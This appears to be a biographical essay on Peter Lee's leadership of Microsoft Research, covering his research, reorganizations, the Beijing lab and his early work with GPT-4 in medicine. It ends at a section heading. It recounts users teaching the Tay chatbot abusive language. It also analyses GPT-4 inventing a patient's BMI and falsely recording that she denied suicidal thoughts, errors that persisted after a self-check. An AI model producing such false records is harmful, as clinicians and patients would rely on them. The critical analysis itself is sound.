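# Peter Lee's leadership of Microsoft Research, 2013 to 2026

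## From Carnegie Mellon and DARPA to Microsoft Research, 1987 to 2019

Peter Lee is an American computer scientist who twice led Microsoft Research, the research organization Microsoft founded in 1991. He first became its head in July 2013. From early 2015 he ran MSR NExT, a unit that made up about half of the organization, and then Microsoft's healthcare work. He led all of Microsoft Research again from March 2020 to March 2026. His last role at the company, president of Microsoft Science, concerned the use of AI in the physical, biological and medical sciences. Stiffler (2026), in *Microsoft executives Peter Lee, president of Microsoft Science, and EVP Ryan Roslansky*, reported on 1 October that he was leaving. Two weeks later Bishop (2026), in *Microsoft’s top science exec is leaving to fulfill a childhood dream*, reported that he was joining the Mercedes Formula 1 team as an adviser on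 AI.

Microsoft Research has laboratories in several countries and does both basic and applied research, according to Microsoft's (2010) announcement of Lee's arrival. In basic research, also called "blue sky" research, researchers choose their own projects with no product in view. Incubation means developing a research result into a possible product or line of business before a product division takes it over. Microsoft shifted the balance between basic research and incubation several times while Lee was there, and most of the changes to his job followed from that. In his later years, much of the work concerned large language models, AI systems trained on very large amounts of text to predict what comes next, which can then answer questions and carry out tasks in words. Microsoft has been a partner of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, since 2019. Albergotti (2025) called this commitment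 "a massive bet" in *Microsoft research chief on the importance of self-disruption*.

### Proof-carrying code

Lee joined the faculty of Carnegie Mellon University in 1987, after a doctorate at the University of Michigan. He began as a theorist in formal semantics, the mathematical study of what programs mean. In 2010 he told Knies, in *New Redmond Lab Head Seeks Elegance*, that the networking specialists in the offices on either side of his kept asking what use his work was. When he answered that it was beautiful, they suggested the fine-arts school. He thought this somewhat unfair, but it led him to look for a practical use for the mathematics, which he found in software reliability and security.

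His best-known research, with George Necula, deals with a common predicament. A computer often has to run a program from someone its owner has no particular reason to trust. The danger is greatest when the program will run inside the kernel, the core of the operating system, where one bad instruction can bring down everything else. Proof-carrying code moves the burden of showing that the program is safe onto whoever supplies it. Lee (1996), in *Proof-Carrying Code*, set out the procedure:

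1. The receiver publishes a safety policy, a formal definition of what counts as safe, which also fixes how an outside program may interact with the receiver's system.
2. The supplier compiles the program, proves that it obeys the policy, and encloses the proof in the file.
3. The receiver checks the proof.
4. If the proof is valid, the receiver runs the program.

The supplier has to find the proof, which may be hard, but a simple program can check it mechanically. The receiver therefore doesn't need to trust the supplier, or even know who the supplier is. The proof guarantees only that the program follows the policy, so the program can still do its job badly.

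Necula and Lee (1996), in *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking*, tried the method on packet filters, small programs that sort network traffic inside the kernel. Each proof had to be checked only once, which took 1 to 3 milliseconds, and the filters then ran without safety checks. They were faster than filters built by three rival methods, including one that required programmers to use a safe language. The test was small, Necula and Lee had tuned the programs by hand in assembly language, and they called the experience preliminary. They later demonstrated a certifying compiler, which turns ordinary source code into a program with its proof attached, so nobody has to construct the proof by hand. Lee received Carnegie Mellon's Allen Newell Award for Research Excellence for the work and went on to head the computer science department.

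### The balloon contest

In 2009 Lee left for the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds high-risk research for the US military, to set up a new office there. Almost immediately, the agency's director gave him ten rising military officers on a three-month internship to direct on a project. Lee told Knies that they were furious. He turned down their first two proposals and gave them a lecture on social media research. Some students had just made the news by photographing the earth from a weather balloon, and the officers next proposed searching for missing children or downed pilots with homemade surveillance. Lee pointed out that the law forbids the military to carry out surveillance of US citizens, and suggested making the balloons the object of the search instead.

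On 5 December 2009 DARPA moored ten red balloons, each eight feet across, in parks around the contiguous United States and offered $40,000 to the first person to report where all ten were. According to the agency's project report (DARPA 2010), the purpose was to find out how quickly social networks could mobilize people to solve a problem that defeated conventional intelligence methods. A senior analyst at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency had called the task "impossible". Lee also wanted to convince four-star generals that social media could be useful to them, according to a 2014 Seattle Times profile republished by Government Technology as *Innovator Instigator Peter Lee Shakes Up Microsoft Research*.

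A team from the MIT Media Lab found all ten balloons in 8 hours and 52 minutes. According to Discover's *MIT Team Uses 4,600 Informants to Win DARPA Scavenger Hunt*, the team had set aside $4,000 of the prize for each balloon. The first person to see it would get $2,000, and the people in the chain of contacts that led from that person to the team would get smaller sums. People could therefore earn money by recruiting friends as well as by looking for balloons, and the scheme reached almost 5,400 people in about 36 hours.

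The contest largely showed what it was meant to show, but television coverage helped the winners, and DARPA concluded that traditional mass media were more predictable than viral spread, which was very fast but did not always happen. Lee later spoke of several million participants, while the agency estimated about 350,000 and counted between 50 and 100 serious teams. Sabotage was common. Some teams deliberately filed many of the false reports to confuse the others, and someone in Michigan put up a decoy balloon with an impostor DARPA official beside it. Lee told Knies at the time how much the agency had learned about collaboration online "in highly adversarial environments", a fact relevant to what happened to him at Microsoft six years later.

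### Taking over from Rick Rashid

Lee joined Microsoft on 27 September 2010 as managing director of its research laboratory in Redmond, where the company has its headquarters. He then headed Microsoft Research USA, which had seven laboratories and over 500 people, according to his biography in *MSRNE 5th Anniversary Symposium* (Chayes, Lee and Wing). In July 2013 the chief executive, Steve Ballmer, reorganized the company. Rick Rashid, who had built Microsoft Research and led it for more than two decades, moved to the operating systems group, and Lee took his place. The technology news site GeekWire reported that Jeannette Wing would run the core laboratories and report to Lee. Wing, a specialist in formal methods and security, had also come from Carnegie Mellon, and Microsoft had hired her to head its research outside the United States (Microsoft 2012). Lee at first reported to Eric Rudder,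 the head of strategy and research. Late that year Harry Shum, a computer vision researcher who had also worked on the Bing search engine, became executive vice president for technology and research, and Lee began reporting to him.

That July, Lee told a gathering of university researchers that the reorganization would not change the mission. "No part of Microsoft's business can tell us what to do," he said, as GeekWire reported. He gave the example of a few researchers who had wanted to try neural networks for speech recognition some years earlier. Lee admitted that he would have been skeptical, but the work led to improvements that spread through the industry. He concluded that managers should put aside their own technical judgment and "just bet on the people".

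Investors had been pressing for more commercial results. *The Future of Microsoft Research*, a November 2013 interview in Xconomy, described an organization of some 1,100 scientists and engineers that many had faulted for doing little for the bottom line. Lee replied that it had contributed to virtually every Microsoft product and took only about 1 percent of the company's budget, roughly what Microsoft spent on artwork and lawns. According to Xconomy, he also seemed more willing to share research with outsiders than an earlier research chief had been. In Scientific American's *How Microsoft’s 1 Percenters Balance Basic Research with Short-Term Success*, Lee expressed the opposite worry to the investors', that his researchers were perhaps too devoted to helping Microsoft win in the current market. He said product work was important but was not why the laboratory existed.

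Lee's argument only partly answered his critics. He counted the technology that had gone into products Microsoft already sold, such as Windows and Office, but their complaint was largely about products it never made or made too late. Quartz's *Microsoft is (finally) making a change to its research team to function* gave the example of digital mapping, which Microsoft's researchers had pioneered in 1998 but nobody made a business of until Google Maps in 2005.

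Lee responded by managing research as a portfolio. In 2010 he had described three lanes that deserved about equal emphasis: curiosity-driven research, help for the product groups, and disruptive ideas that might threaten Microsoft's own business. As head of Microsoft Research, he divided the work into four quadrants instead. In his talk *Keynote Presentation*, one axis runs from short-term to long-term work and the other from reacting to problems to open-ended exploration. The four kinds of research were solving immediate problems, improving existing technologies, disruptive and game-changing work, and pure curiosity. Immediate problems clearly belong in the short-term, reactive corner and curiosity in the opposite corner. Lee required his managers to have a strategy for each of the four and to be able to show achievements in each.

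This technically kept the July promise, since no product division was giving orders. But a manager whose group did only theory now had to account for the other three quadrants, and Shum meanwhile was placing at least one researcher in every product planning team. Lee said the changes caused some discomfort and that creative people need a certain amount of it. He also set up a Special Projects group for potentially disruptive technology. Digital Trends noted in its interview with him that the press had likened the group to Google X, Google's laboratory for long-shot projects.

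### The closure of the Silicon Valley laboratory

On 18 September 2014 Microsoft called the staff of its Silicon Valley research laboratory to a short meeting and told them it was closing. They had until the end of the weekend to clear their desks. GeekWire reported that Microsoft cut about 50 research jobs, and the company called the closure an "organizational consolidation". The laboratory had opened in 2001 and worked mainly on distributed computing, along with privacy, security and related theory. The Computing Research Association's *The Closing of MSR Silicon Valley and MSR’s Letter to the Academic* (2014) said that many in the field considered the laboratory's work exceptional.

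Omer Reingold, a theorist who lost his job there, wrote on the blog Windows on Theory (2014) that Microsoft had given no substantial explanation for the closure. He argued that lack of impact could not be the reason, because researchers there had found ways to store data in Microsoft's cloud with much less duplication, which saved the company very large sums. His guess, which he labeled speculation, was that management was changing the nature of Microsoft Research and had closed the laboratory that most purely represented its old character.

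Microsoft Research may simply have closed the laboratory to meet its share of company-wide job cuts. Satya Nadella, who had succeeded Ballmer that February, was cutting 18,000 jobs, and Reingold put the reduction at roughly 5 percent of the workforce outside the newly acquired Nokia business. Microsoft Research lost fifty of some 1,100 posts, a little under 5 percent. This would explain the size of the cut but not the choice of laboratory, for which Reingold's guess is still reasonable.

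In October a group of prominent academics protested the closure in an open letter that began "Dear Harry, Peter, and Jeannette". According to IEEE Spectrum's *Scientific Community Blasts Microsoft for Closing of Silicon Valley Lab*, the signatories expressed shock at the harsh dismissals, pointed out that an autumn layoff left many of the researchers without academic openings for a year, and said they could no longer recommend Microsoft as highly to their students. Shum replied in *Microsoft Open Letter to Academic Research Community*, which Lee did not sign. Shum explained that every organization in the company had to take part in the reductions, so the demand for cuts came from above Lee. He called the decisions within Microsoft Research "extremely complicated and personally painful", but neither he nor Reingold named the people who made them. As head of the organization, Lee very probably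 had a say in which laboratory closed, but neither Shum's letter nor Reingold's account shows that the choice was his.

### MSR NExT

In February 2014, Microsoft's researchers showed Nadella a system that translated speech in real time. He gave them three months to get it working in Skype, the company's internet calling service, and they did. Lee was struck that Skype's managers embraced the idea. "Skype had every reason to push back," he told the New York Times, in a passage that the University of Washington (2015) reposted.

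Lee then proposed that part of Microsoft Research should routinely work this way. He said in Business Insider's *When Microsoft needs a tech 'miracle,' this is the team that answers* that in his wildest dreams, perhaps 15 percent of the organization would take it up. Nadella and Shum told him he was being "way too timid". About 500 researchers, half the total, went into MSR NExT (New Experiences and Technologies), which Lee led. Wing led the other half, which kept to more academic work. Quartz, drawing on a Bloomberg article, credited the split to Nadella alone. Both accounts could be true if Lee proposed the idea and Nadella decided its scale, but the story of the timid first proposal comes only from Lee.

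Accounts also differ on when NExT began. Bloomberg dated the reassignment of about 500 people to late 2014, according to Business Insider's *How Microsoft is trying to get its coolest technology into your hands*. In an August 2016 interview, Lee dated his idea to about 18 months earlier, or around February 2015. Business Insider's *Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella is doubling down on his strategy with a* says he became leader of NExT in early 2015. Most likely, Microsoft began moving people in late 2014 and NExT was running under Lee by early 2015. His first spell as head of the whole organization thus lasted about a year and a half.

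To get funding, a NExT team first had to state one specific goal as a yes-or-no question, on which Microsoft would later judge it. Lee's example was "can we build a bot that humans will want to interact with every day?" A "launch team" of executives then considered the goal. Lee said they acted very much like the partners of a venture capital firm, releasing staff and capital if they liked what they heard. Approved projects went to one of three groups. Yi-Min Wang's group solved particular problems on request, for instance for HoloLens, Microsoft's holographic goggles. Norm Whitaker's took on long shots such as undersea data centers, and Hsiao-Wuen Hon's worked in China.

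This is hard to reconcile with what Lee had said in 2013. He had praised managers who ignored their own technical doubts and bet on people, whereas NExT had executives betting on goals. Lee admitted he would have doubted the neural-network speech project, and a launch team of people like him might well have rejected it. He defended the reorganization by saying that some researchers wanted science for its own sake and could still pursue it under Wing, while others were leaving for Google and Facebook because they wanted to see their work in use. That defense is partly fair, but the academic side was now half the size of the old organization. CIO's *Microsoft's research reorg chips away at what made Silicon Valley magic* said Microsoft was still doing pure research, "just less of it".

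NExT's success is harder to judge than its publicity suggests. Business Insider listed Skype's translator and XiaoIce, a hugely popular Chinese chatbot, among NExT's products, but Microsoft demonstrated the translator months before NExT existed and, according to a commentary from Santa Clara University, released XiaoIce in 2014. Both are better evidence that researchers and product teams could already work together when a chief executive insisted.

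### Tay

NExT's best-known project, the chatbot Tay, was a failure. Microsoft's researchers and the Bing team released it on Twitter on 23 March 2016. Tay imitated the way a 19-year-old woman talks and used people's replies to refine its own conversation. Fortune (2016) reported Microsoft's promise that Tay would get smarter the more people talked to it. Users began teaching it abusive language. Within 24 hours it was posting racist, sexist and xenophobic slurs, according to International Business Times' *Microsoft apologises for teen AI Tay's behaviour and talks about what went*, and Microsoft took it offline.

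Lee apologized on the company's blog on 25 March, writing that Microsoft was "deeply sorry for the unintended offensive and hurtful tweets" (quoted the same day in Vanian, 2016, *Microsoft Says It’s Deeply Sorry For Its Offensive Chat Bot*). He admitted that the team had prepared for many kinds of abuse but had made a critical oversight in missing the one that a group of users found. He said Tay would return only when Microsoft could better anticipate malicious intent. But he also defended releasing such systems, arguing that to get AI right, developers have to test it repeatedly with many people, often in public.

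This has some merit, because what a chatbot does depends on what people type into it, and a few dozen testers in Redmond will not think of everything a hostile crowd will. Lee could also point to XiaoIce, which had talked with about 15 million people in China without this kind of trouble.

However, the argument supports wide testing in general, and Tay was a rather reckless form of it. Microsoft could have shown the bot to many people without letting it learn from them, or let it learn from a limited group first. Twitter's reputation was well known, and Motherboard remarked that the company seemed to have missed it completely. XiaoIce's good record in China was weak evidence of how a different public would treat a different bot. Lee had also seen what happens when an online crowd has a reason to cheat, since rival teams had flooded his own balloon contest with false reports. Microsoft still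 lacked the control over the system that public testing requires. Five days after the apology, according to Wikipedia's *Tay (chatbot)*, it accidentally put Tay back on Twitter while testing it, and the bot began posting about drugs.

### The AI and Research group, and healthcare

Microsoft kept merging research with products after Tay. On 29 September 2016 Microsoft (2016) announced an AI and Research Group of more than 5,000 computer scientists and engineers under Shum. The group combined all of Microsoft Research, including NExT, with the teams behind Bing and Cortana, the company's digital assistant. Shum had already expanded the research organization's mission to include incubating new technologies and businesses. The researchers now had the same boss as a good part of the business, three years after Lee promised that no part of it could tell them what to do.

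Lee stayed in the new group as a corporate vice president in charge of incubation. ITU's *Peter Lee*, a biography from this period, lists his incubation projects as computer vision, new chips for Microsoft's cloud, undersea data centers, data storage in DNA, the two chatbots and, last, "healthcare innovation". Healthcare became his main job, and he ran Microsoft's work in it until March 2020, when the company put him back in charge of all of Microsoft Research.

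## Microsoft Research under Kevin Scott, 2020 to 2026

Lee regained leadership of all of Microsoft Research after a change in management above him. On 13 November 2019, Microsoft announced that Harry Shum would leave after 23 years with the company. Kevin Scott, the chief technology officer, took over Shum's duties the same day while keeping his own job. Those duties included running the AI and Research group, which contained Microsoft Research. Thorp-Lancaster noted in *Microsoft AI and Research chief Harry Shum leaving company* that Scott had earlier run engineering and operations at LinkedIn, which Microsoft owns. Scott reported directly to Satya Nadella, according to DT Next's *Microsoft AI boss Harry Shum to leave firm in 2020* (2019).

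Eric Horvitz, an AI researcher who had joined Microsoft in 1993, directed Microsoft Research Labs until March 2020, when he became the company's first chief scientific officer and Lee replaced him. Lee's job was larger than Horvitz's had been. GeekWire reported that Lee kept Microsoft Healthcare and also took charge of teams trying to turn research into new businesses, among them Research Canvas, Healthcare NExt and Foundry99. Since 2015 Lee had run goal-driven projects while somebody else ran the more academic laboratories, and he now ran both.

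GeekWire did not name Lee's new boss, but it was almost certainly Scott, since Shum had led Microsoft Research and Scott had taken over Shum's responsibilities.

Horvitz's new post was mainly to provide scientific leadership across the company. Bekker (2020) reported in *Former Microsoft Research Director Becomes Its First Chief Scientific Officer* that his office would cover the principles and applications of AI along with biology, physics, sustainability, economics and several other fields. He could still start his own research. He worried that people might use open-source AI tools to redesign toxins so that biosecurity software would miss them, and began the Paraphrase Project to find ways to strengthen that software. Microsoft Research (2025) included the project in its review of the year, so some of the work that appeared under the organization's name in this period did not begin with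 Lee.

Lee's title was corporate vice president for Research and Incubation, or "Incubations" in later versions. Concordia's *Dr. Peter Lee Ph.D* (2020), a biography from that September, describes Research as the laboratories, then in eight locations around the world, and Incubation as several new lines of business. The largest of these was healthcare and life sciences, the area of Lee's previous job.

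Some accounts give a later start date. GeekWire wrote in 2026 that Lee "took the helm" of Microsoft Research in September 2022. That can't be right as it stands, because the same site had announced his appointment two and a half years before that. Most likely he became president in September 2022, though this is an inference from his titles. *Microsoft Research*, a video for the organization's 30th anniversary in 2021, still describes him as a corporate vice president. A later National Academy of Medicine biography, *Peter Lee, PhD*, describes him as president, with nine laboratories and otherwise much the same duties.

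### Who controlled Microsoft's AI

Large language models became central to Microsoft's products while Lee led its research, but OpenAI, rather than his organization, made the most capable ones. In a memo to employees in March 2024, Nadella called OpenAI Microsoft's "most strategic and important partnership". He wrote that Microsoft would keep building both computing infrastructure for OpenAI's models and products based on them.

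The memo also announced a new division, Microsoft AI, which was outside Lee's control. Its head, Mustafa Suleyman, reported to Nadella. He had co-founded the AI laboratory DeepMind and later the startup Inflection. Inflection's chief scientist, Karén Simonyan, took the same role in the new division, and several of their colleagues came too. Suleyman took over the AI assistant Copilot, the Bing search engine, the Edge browser and a team working on generative AI, and was responsible for consumer AI research as well as products. Scott continued to oversee AI strategy for the whole company, including its partnerships and the design of its systems. Nadella said there were no other changes to the organization, so Lee presumably still reported to Scott.

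This left Lee with a lot of research but little say over the models that Microsoft's customers used. His researchers may still have had the independence he promised in 2013, but it mattered less now that the most important models in the field belonged to another company. Scott handled the partnership with that company and brought Lee in to see GPT-4 before its release.

Microsoft Research built language models, mostly small and efficient ones. Its AI Frontiers laboratory produced the Phi family of models and AutoGen, a framework for building AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks with some independence. John Langford, a machine-learning researcher, helped organize the laboratory in 2023. In a blog post covered by EconoTimes' *John Langford Says Microsoft AI Reorganization Clashed With His Research Priorities* (2026), he recalled wanting to let researchers take on work that individuals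 could hardly do in competition with larger and better-supported teams. He put the group's size at about 50 people. His reason for starting it suggests that the older way of working, in which a researcher picked a problem and pursued it with a few colleagues, no longer suited this part of AI very well.

AI Frontiers moved out of Microsoft Research six months after Lee stopped leading it. The laboratory announced on its *AI Frontiers* page that it had become part of Microsoft AI on 14 September 2026 and would pursue the same goals. Langford found places for his people and left the company. He wrote that the former Inflection leaders who ran Microsoft AI believed in "scaling, and aggressively not research", meaning that they preferred making models larger to looking for better methods.

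Langford is hardly neutral, and he conceded that scaling gives a business more predictable returns, but there is some evidence for his side. He is an author of a paper on a modified transformer, the design that underlies most language models. Versions with a billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, did as well or nearly as well as standard ones trained on about 50 percent more text. But a billion parameters is very small by current standards, and the saving may shrink or disappear in a frontier model. A company deciding where to put its computing power can reasonably prefer scaling as the safer choice, but that leaves less for the kind of research that Lee's organization existed to do.

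The 2024 arrangement has changed in other ways. By October 2026, Copilot had its own executive vice presidents, according to Millward (2026) in *Microsoft's Ryan Roslansky To Exit, Copilot Maker Shifts Leadership*.

### The Beijing laboratory

Lee had more influence over the future of Microsoft Research Asia, which Microsoft opened in Beijing in 1998 with Shum among its founding members. The laboratory did early work on speech, image and facial recognition, and became one of the most important AI laboratories in the world. By the 2020s, US officials were asking Microsoft whether it could keep running a 200-person advanced technology laboratory in China.

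*Microsoft Debates What to Do With A.I. Lab in China*, a New York Times article from January 2024, reported that Nadella, the company's president Brad Smith and other leaders had been debating what to do with the laboratory for at least a year. People who knew of the discussions described two hypothetical dangers, that China might hack or infiltrate the laboratory and that the laboratory's researchers might leave for Chinese companies that work closely with the government. Former members had already taken senior jobs at Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent, and some had helped found Megvii, a facial recognition company that contributed to China's surveillance system.

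Lee and Scott both wanted to keep the Beijing laboratory because, in their view, it had produced critical breakthroughs. Smith and Bill Gates also supported it. Microsoft meanwhile restricted the laboratory's work on quantum computing, facial recognition and synthetic media, blocked it from hiring people from universities affiliated with the Chinese military, and kept its researchers off the small teams with early access to GPT-4. Researchers who relocated to an outpost in Vancouver had free use of OpenAI's systems and the computing power they needed. The previous June, the Financial Times had reported the plan to move some of the best AI researchers there, according to TechNode's *Microsoft to move top AI experts from China to lab in Canada* (2023).

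Lee told the Times, "There has been no discussion or advocacy to close Microsoft Research Asia." This is difficult to believe as worded. The newspaper's sources said that closing or moving the laboratory had come up, though the leadership favored keeping it. CTech's *Microsoft once saw China as unthinkable to leave*, a version of a Reuters report, cited two more people in August 2026 who said that Microsoft had considered shutting down its research operation in China and had chosen to relocate some top researchers instead. All these sources are anonymous, and Lee may have meant that nobody had made a formal proposal. But he had good cause to be categorical, because he was speaking to a staff who would have taken any hint of closure as a reason to look for other jobs.

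Pointing to past breakthroughs did not really address the officials' concern, since a laboratory that produces excellent work also trains excellent people for other employers. Microsoft's attempt to move its staff gave Lee's position better support. According to CTech, the company offered 1,000 of its top engineers in China a transfer to the United States or one of three other Western countries in 2024, and only about a third accepted. Many senior engineers went to Chinese universities and technology companies instead. The offer went to engineers across the company, not only Lee's researchers, but closing the laboratory would probably have had a similar effect, bringing about one of the outcomes Washington feared.

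Lee's side won, though perhaps not because of him. Microsoft considered leaving the Chinese market altogether in 2023, according to the Reuters report carried by AsiaOne as *Microsoft retreats in China* (2026). It stayed because it profited from serving Chinese companies abroad, such as TikTok's owner, ByteDance, and wanted access to Chinese engineers. Microsoft Research Asia still listed its Beijing address in September 2026, and by then it also had laboratories in Vancouver, Singapore and Tokyo.

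### Results in chemistry and medicine

Much of the work that Lee's organization publicized in his last years as its head applied AI to the natural sciences. One result concerned density functional theory, a method that chemists use to calculate how atoms and molecules will behave without having to make the substance first. An exact quantum description of N electrons is a function of 3N coordinates, three for each electron, and beyond the smallest molecules it becomes far too complicated to solve. Density functional theory works instead with the electron density ρ, which depends on only three coordinates however many electrons there are. The energy of the electrons is then a sum of four terms:

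E[ρ] = T[ρ] + V[ρ] + J[ρ] + Exc[ρ]

T is the kinetic energy the electrons would have if they did not interact, V is their attraction to the nuclei, and J is the ordinary electrical repulsion within the cloud of electrons. Computers can calculate these three well. The last term, called exchange-correlation, covers the remaining effects of the electrons on one another. The theory guarantees that a correct formula for it exists but does not supply one, so for decades researchers have designed approximations by hand, and much of the method's error comes from them. Even small errors matter, because at room temperature a mistake of one kilocalorie per mole in a reaction's energy barrier changes its predicted speed about fivefold.

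Microsoft's researchers used deep learning to produce a new version of the exchange-correlation term, which they named Skala. Microsoft Research said that Skala "dramatically improves" the accuracy of the calculations, but its review did not give a figure. The approach is attractive because it replaces only the part of the method whose exact form is unknown and keeps the established physics. Like other learned models, Skala may be less accurate on substances unlike those in its training data.

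The second result, GigaTIME, is closer to what Lee chose to work on afterward. It models the tumor microenvironment, which consists of the immune cells, blood vessels and other tissue that surround a cancer and affect how it grows and responds to treatment. Measuring this in detail for thousands of patients is expensive. GigaTIME uses multimodal AI, which handles more than one kind of data, to generate a virtual population in which researchers can study the microenvironment on a larger scale. Microsoft Research said it could speed up discoveries and improve cancer treatment. Findings from a virtual population still need confirmation in real patients, because if the model has learned a false association, every virtual patient may repeat it, and a larger population will make the error look more certain.

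The laboratory also released BioEmu, a model of the shapes that proteins take as they move, which can generate thousands of structures an hour on a single graphics processor. Science published the BioEmu paper, and Nature published the paper on Aurora, a model that forecasts weather and other atmospheric conditions. By Lee's own count, Microsoft Research had 10 papers in Cell, Nature and Science within 24 months. This is impressive for a software company, but the count favors the scientific projects. Computer scientists publish most of their best work at conferences, so it leaves out most of the computing research that the organization was founded to do.

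### Microsoft Science and Lee's departure

In March 2026 Lee stopped leading Microsoft Research and became president of Microsoft Science. He had spent most of the previous sixteen years managing other people's research. According to GeekWire, he wrote on LinkedIn that the new role was designed "to reduce my management responsibilities" and leave him as much time as possible for technical work. He planned to start with virtual patients, populations and laboratories and their use in biomedical research.

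Igor Tsyganskiy took over Microsoft Research as executive vice president while remaining Microsoft's global chief information security officer, a role he had held since 2023. Lee had combined research with healthcare, which had grown partly out of research, whereas Tsyganskiy now had to run the laboratories alongside security for the entire company. In his own post, he called foundational research essential and said it was "equally important" to turn it into practical results. He now had the same rank as Scott, and GeekWire did not say whether he would report to Scott, as Lee presumably had, or to Nadella.

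Lee stayed in the new post for little more than six months. Stiffler reported his departure on 1 October 2026, along with that of Ryan Roslansky, the executive vice president in charge of LinkedIn and Microsoft Office. Herrera (2026), in *Microsoft's departing science president plans to join Mercedes F1 team*, described both departures as part of a wave of exits that year, as Nadella focused the company on business customers and cloud computing. He added that Microsoft had recently focused Copilot on business rather than general or medical use. This may have made the company less attractive to someone with Lee's interests, though Lee did not give it as a reason for leaving. Herrera named no successor at Microsoft Science. Lee expected to advise the Mercedes Formula 1 team on uses of AI ranging from the physics of the car to financial models, under a one-year contract with an option for a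 second.

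## Early access to GPT-4 and the book on medicine

At the end of summer 2022 OpenAI had a secret language model, codenamed Davinci3, which it released in March 2023 as GPT-4. Kevin Scott and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, decided to show it to a few people who could work out what it might mean for important fields. They assigned medicine to Lee, who had run Microsoft's healthcare work. The two men "pulled me into the tent", Lee said at a Harvard book event in 2023, according to a transcript from Countway Library. Lee recalled in *The AI Revolution in Medicine, Revisited* in 2025 that Altman and Greg Brockman, another OpenAI leader, first presented the model to him. Both accounts could be true if Scott arranged the access and OpenAI gave the demonstration.

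Lee described his assignment in *The AI Revolution in Medicine* (Lee, Goldberg and Kohane), the book that resulted from it. Both companies wanted him to find out how Davinci3 and later systems might affect healthcare and medical research. He used the model every day for more than six months before its release and held thousands of chat sessions with it. The abstract of his March 2023 lecture, *The Emergence of General AI for Medicine* (Lee, 2023), called this a "year-long study", which fits the other dates only if he was counting work on earlier models.

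OpenAI's claims for GPT-4 seemed impossible to Lee at first. When his own researchers were amazed by the model, he was annoyed because he thought they were being duped. He then worried that Microsoft was about to bet heavily on it. He changed his mind once he could try it himself, and GeekWire reported that he told an audience at the University of Washington he had "lost a couple weeks of sleep". Lee jokingly calls this progression the nine stages of AI grief, though he named only seven in the 2025 account. By autumn he had decided that he knew too little medicine for the job, and he called Isaac Kohane, a pediatric endocrinologist who heads biomedical informatics at Harvard Medical School.

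### The scolding

The book opens with an exchange from that autumn. Kohane had written an article in 2017 about his 90-year-old mother, who had heart failure. He used an internet-connected scale and a simple algorithm to adjust her fluid balance daily and keep her out of the hospital. Lee's father was 89 and ill in Southern California, far from Lee. Lee wondered whether a model could stand in for him and keep his father company. He gave Davinci3 the article and asked what it thought of playing Kohane in a conversation with Kohane's mother.

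Davinci3 called the idea "very risky and ethically questionable". It wrote that the mother might need something from her real son, or find out and feel betrayed, and that Kohane might resent the impersonation. It suggested helping the two call each other instead. Lee agreed, but asked it to humor him and typed the mother's lines himself. Davinci3 played the son convincingly. When Lee stopped the role-play and praised the performance, Davinci3 replied that this was no replacement for real contact and added, "I think that Zak and his mother deserve better than that."

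Lee wrote that this stopped him dead in his tracks and made him a better person, because it led him to spend more time with his father. The exchange is good evidence that the model could work out, from a short request, how a deception might hurt each person involved, but poor evidence that it had moral convictions. A system trained on the large body of writing about lying to the old and the sick can produce the objections found there without holding them. Lee said only that disapproval would be admirable *if* the machine had feelings. A few months of further training removed the model's objection. When Lee later put the request to the released GPT-4, it replied that it could "certainly" take on the role, provided everyone knew it was an AI.

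The game went less well than Lee suggested. His imaginary mother, a heart patient, mentioned that she had run out of orange juice, which her doctors did not want her to drink. Davinci3, playing her son, promised to pick some up on the way over, though it could not visit her. Lee wrote only that he was impressed. When he retold the story in 2025, he did not mention that the model had played along.

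Lee and Kohane both missed the old Davinci3. Kohane had argued with it over a diagnosis until they agreed to disagree, and it had told Lee that it should be first author of any research paper about it. Lee said at Harvard that this behavior had "sort of been beaten out of the system", but he thought the politer version was safer for medicine.

### The journal article

On 30 March 2023 the New England Journal of Medicine published "Benefits, Limits, and Risks of GPT-4 as an AI Chatbot for Medicine", by Lee, Sébastien Bubeck and Joseph Petro. Bubeck worked for Lee at Microsoft Research and also led the paper "Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence". Petro worked at Nuance, a maker of medical note-taking software that Microsoft had bought. The journal paper gave one example each of GPT-4 writing a clinical note, answering a medical examination question and advising a doctor informally, which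 doctors call a "curbside consult". All three examples came from the prerelease model in December 2022.

GPT-4 correctly answered more than 90 percent of the questions on the examination American doctors must pass to get a license. This was a big advance on ChatGPT, which had scored at or near the passing mark a few months earlier. In the printed example, a 12-year-old girl has swollen legs and blood in her urine a week after a sore throat. GPT-4 recognized a kidney inflammation that can follow a streptococcal infection, and correctly chose the blood protein that would be abnormal. But the article does not state how many questions the team used or how they chose them. According to the article, GPT-4 had learned from openly available material on the internet, and if that included published practice questions, part of the score could be memory. Even if it did not, the score would measure knowledge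 of well-posed problems with five answers to choose from, and patients' problems are seldom so clearly defined.

In the consultation, a doctor asked what to look for in a patient with chronic lung disease who was short of breath. GPT-4 listed the signs of a flare-up and warned that heart failure or a clot in the lung can look the same. The doctor then reported fatigue and bluish skin, but no sputum. GPT-4 rightly treated this as urgent and recommended measuring the patient's oxygen, but it did not return to the possibility of heart failure or a clot. A doctor in a hurry might not have returned to it either.

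For the clinical note, the authors gave GPT-4 a transcript from a public dataset, in which a doctor sees Meg, a 20-year-old runner with an eating disorder. The doctor weighs her but never says the weight aloud. GPT-4's note nevertheless gave her body mass index (BMI) as 14.8. Researchers call this kind of false or baseless claim, stated as fact, a hallucination. In a second session, the authors gave GPT-4 the transcript and the note and asked which facts in the note were not in the transcript. It named the BMI, and they presented this as a way to use the model to find its own mistakes.

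It caught this one only in part. The second session reported that nobody had mentioned the BMI, but assumed that it came from a real measurement and advised that the note should say so. The doctor then supplied a weight of 87 pounds. Meg is 5 feet 5 inches tall, or 65 inches, so the sum is

BMI = 703 × 87 ÷ 65² ≈ 14.5

The revised note gave her true weight and height, "resulting in a BMI of 14.8". The difference hardly matters for treatment, but the invented number remained after the check, and the note now presented it as the result of a calculation.

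The note had worse errors. It recorded that Meg "denies feeling suicidal". In the transcript, the doctor asks whether she is, and she replies that she is busy and not concerned about happiness, which doesn't answer the question. The note also described a discussion with her mother about hospitalization, but the transcript ends with the doctor proposing to bring the mother in. The second session listed neither problem, and both statements stayed in the revision, which the authors described as corrected. A false record that a young woman with anorexia has denied suicidal thoughts could do harm, because the next doctor may not ask again.

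The book reports that the released GPT-4 no longer invented the BMI. Lee printed the newer version's note, which also described Meg as "not suicidal". While discussing how hard such mistakes are to spot, he wrote that the note "looks fine, and indeed it is".

### What the book argued

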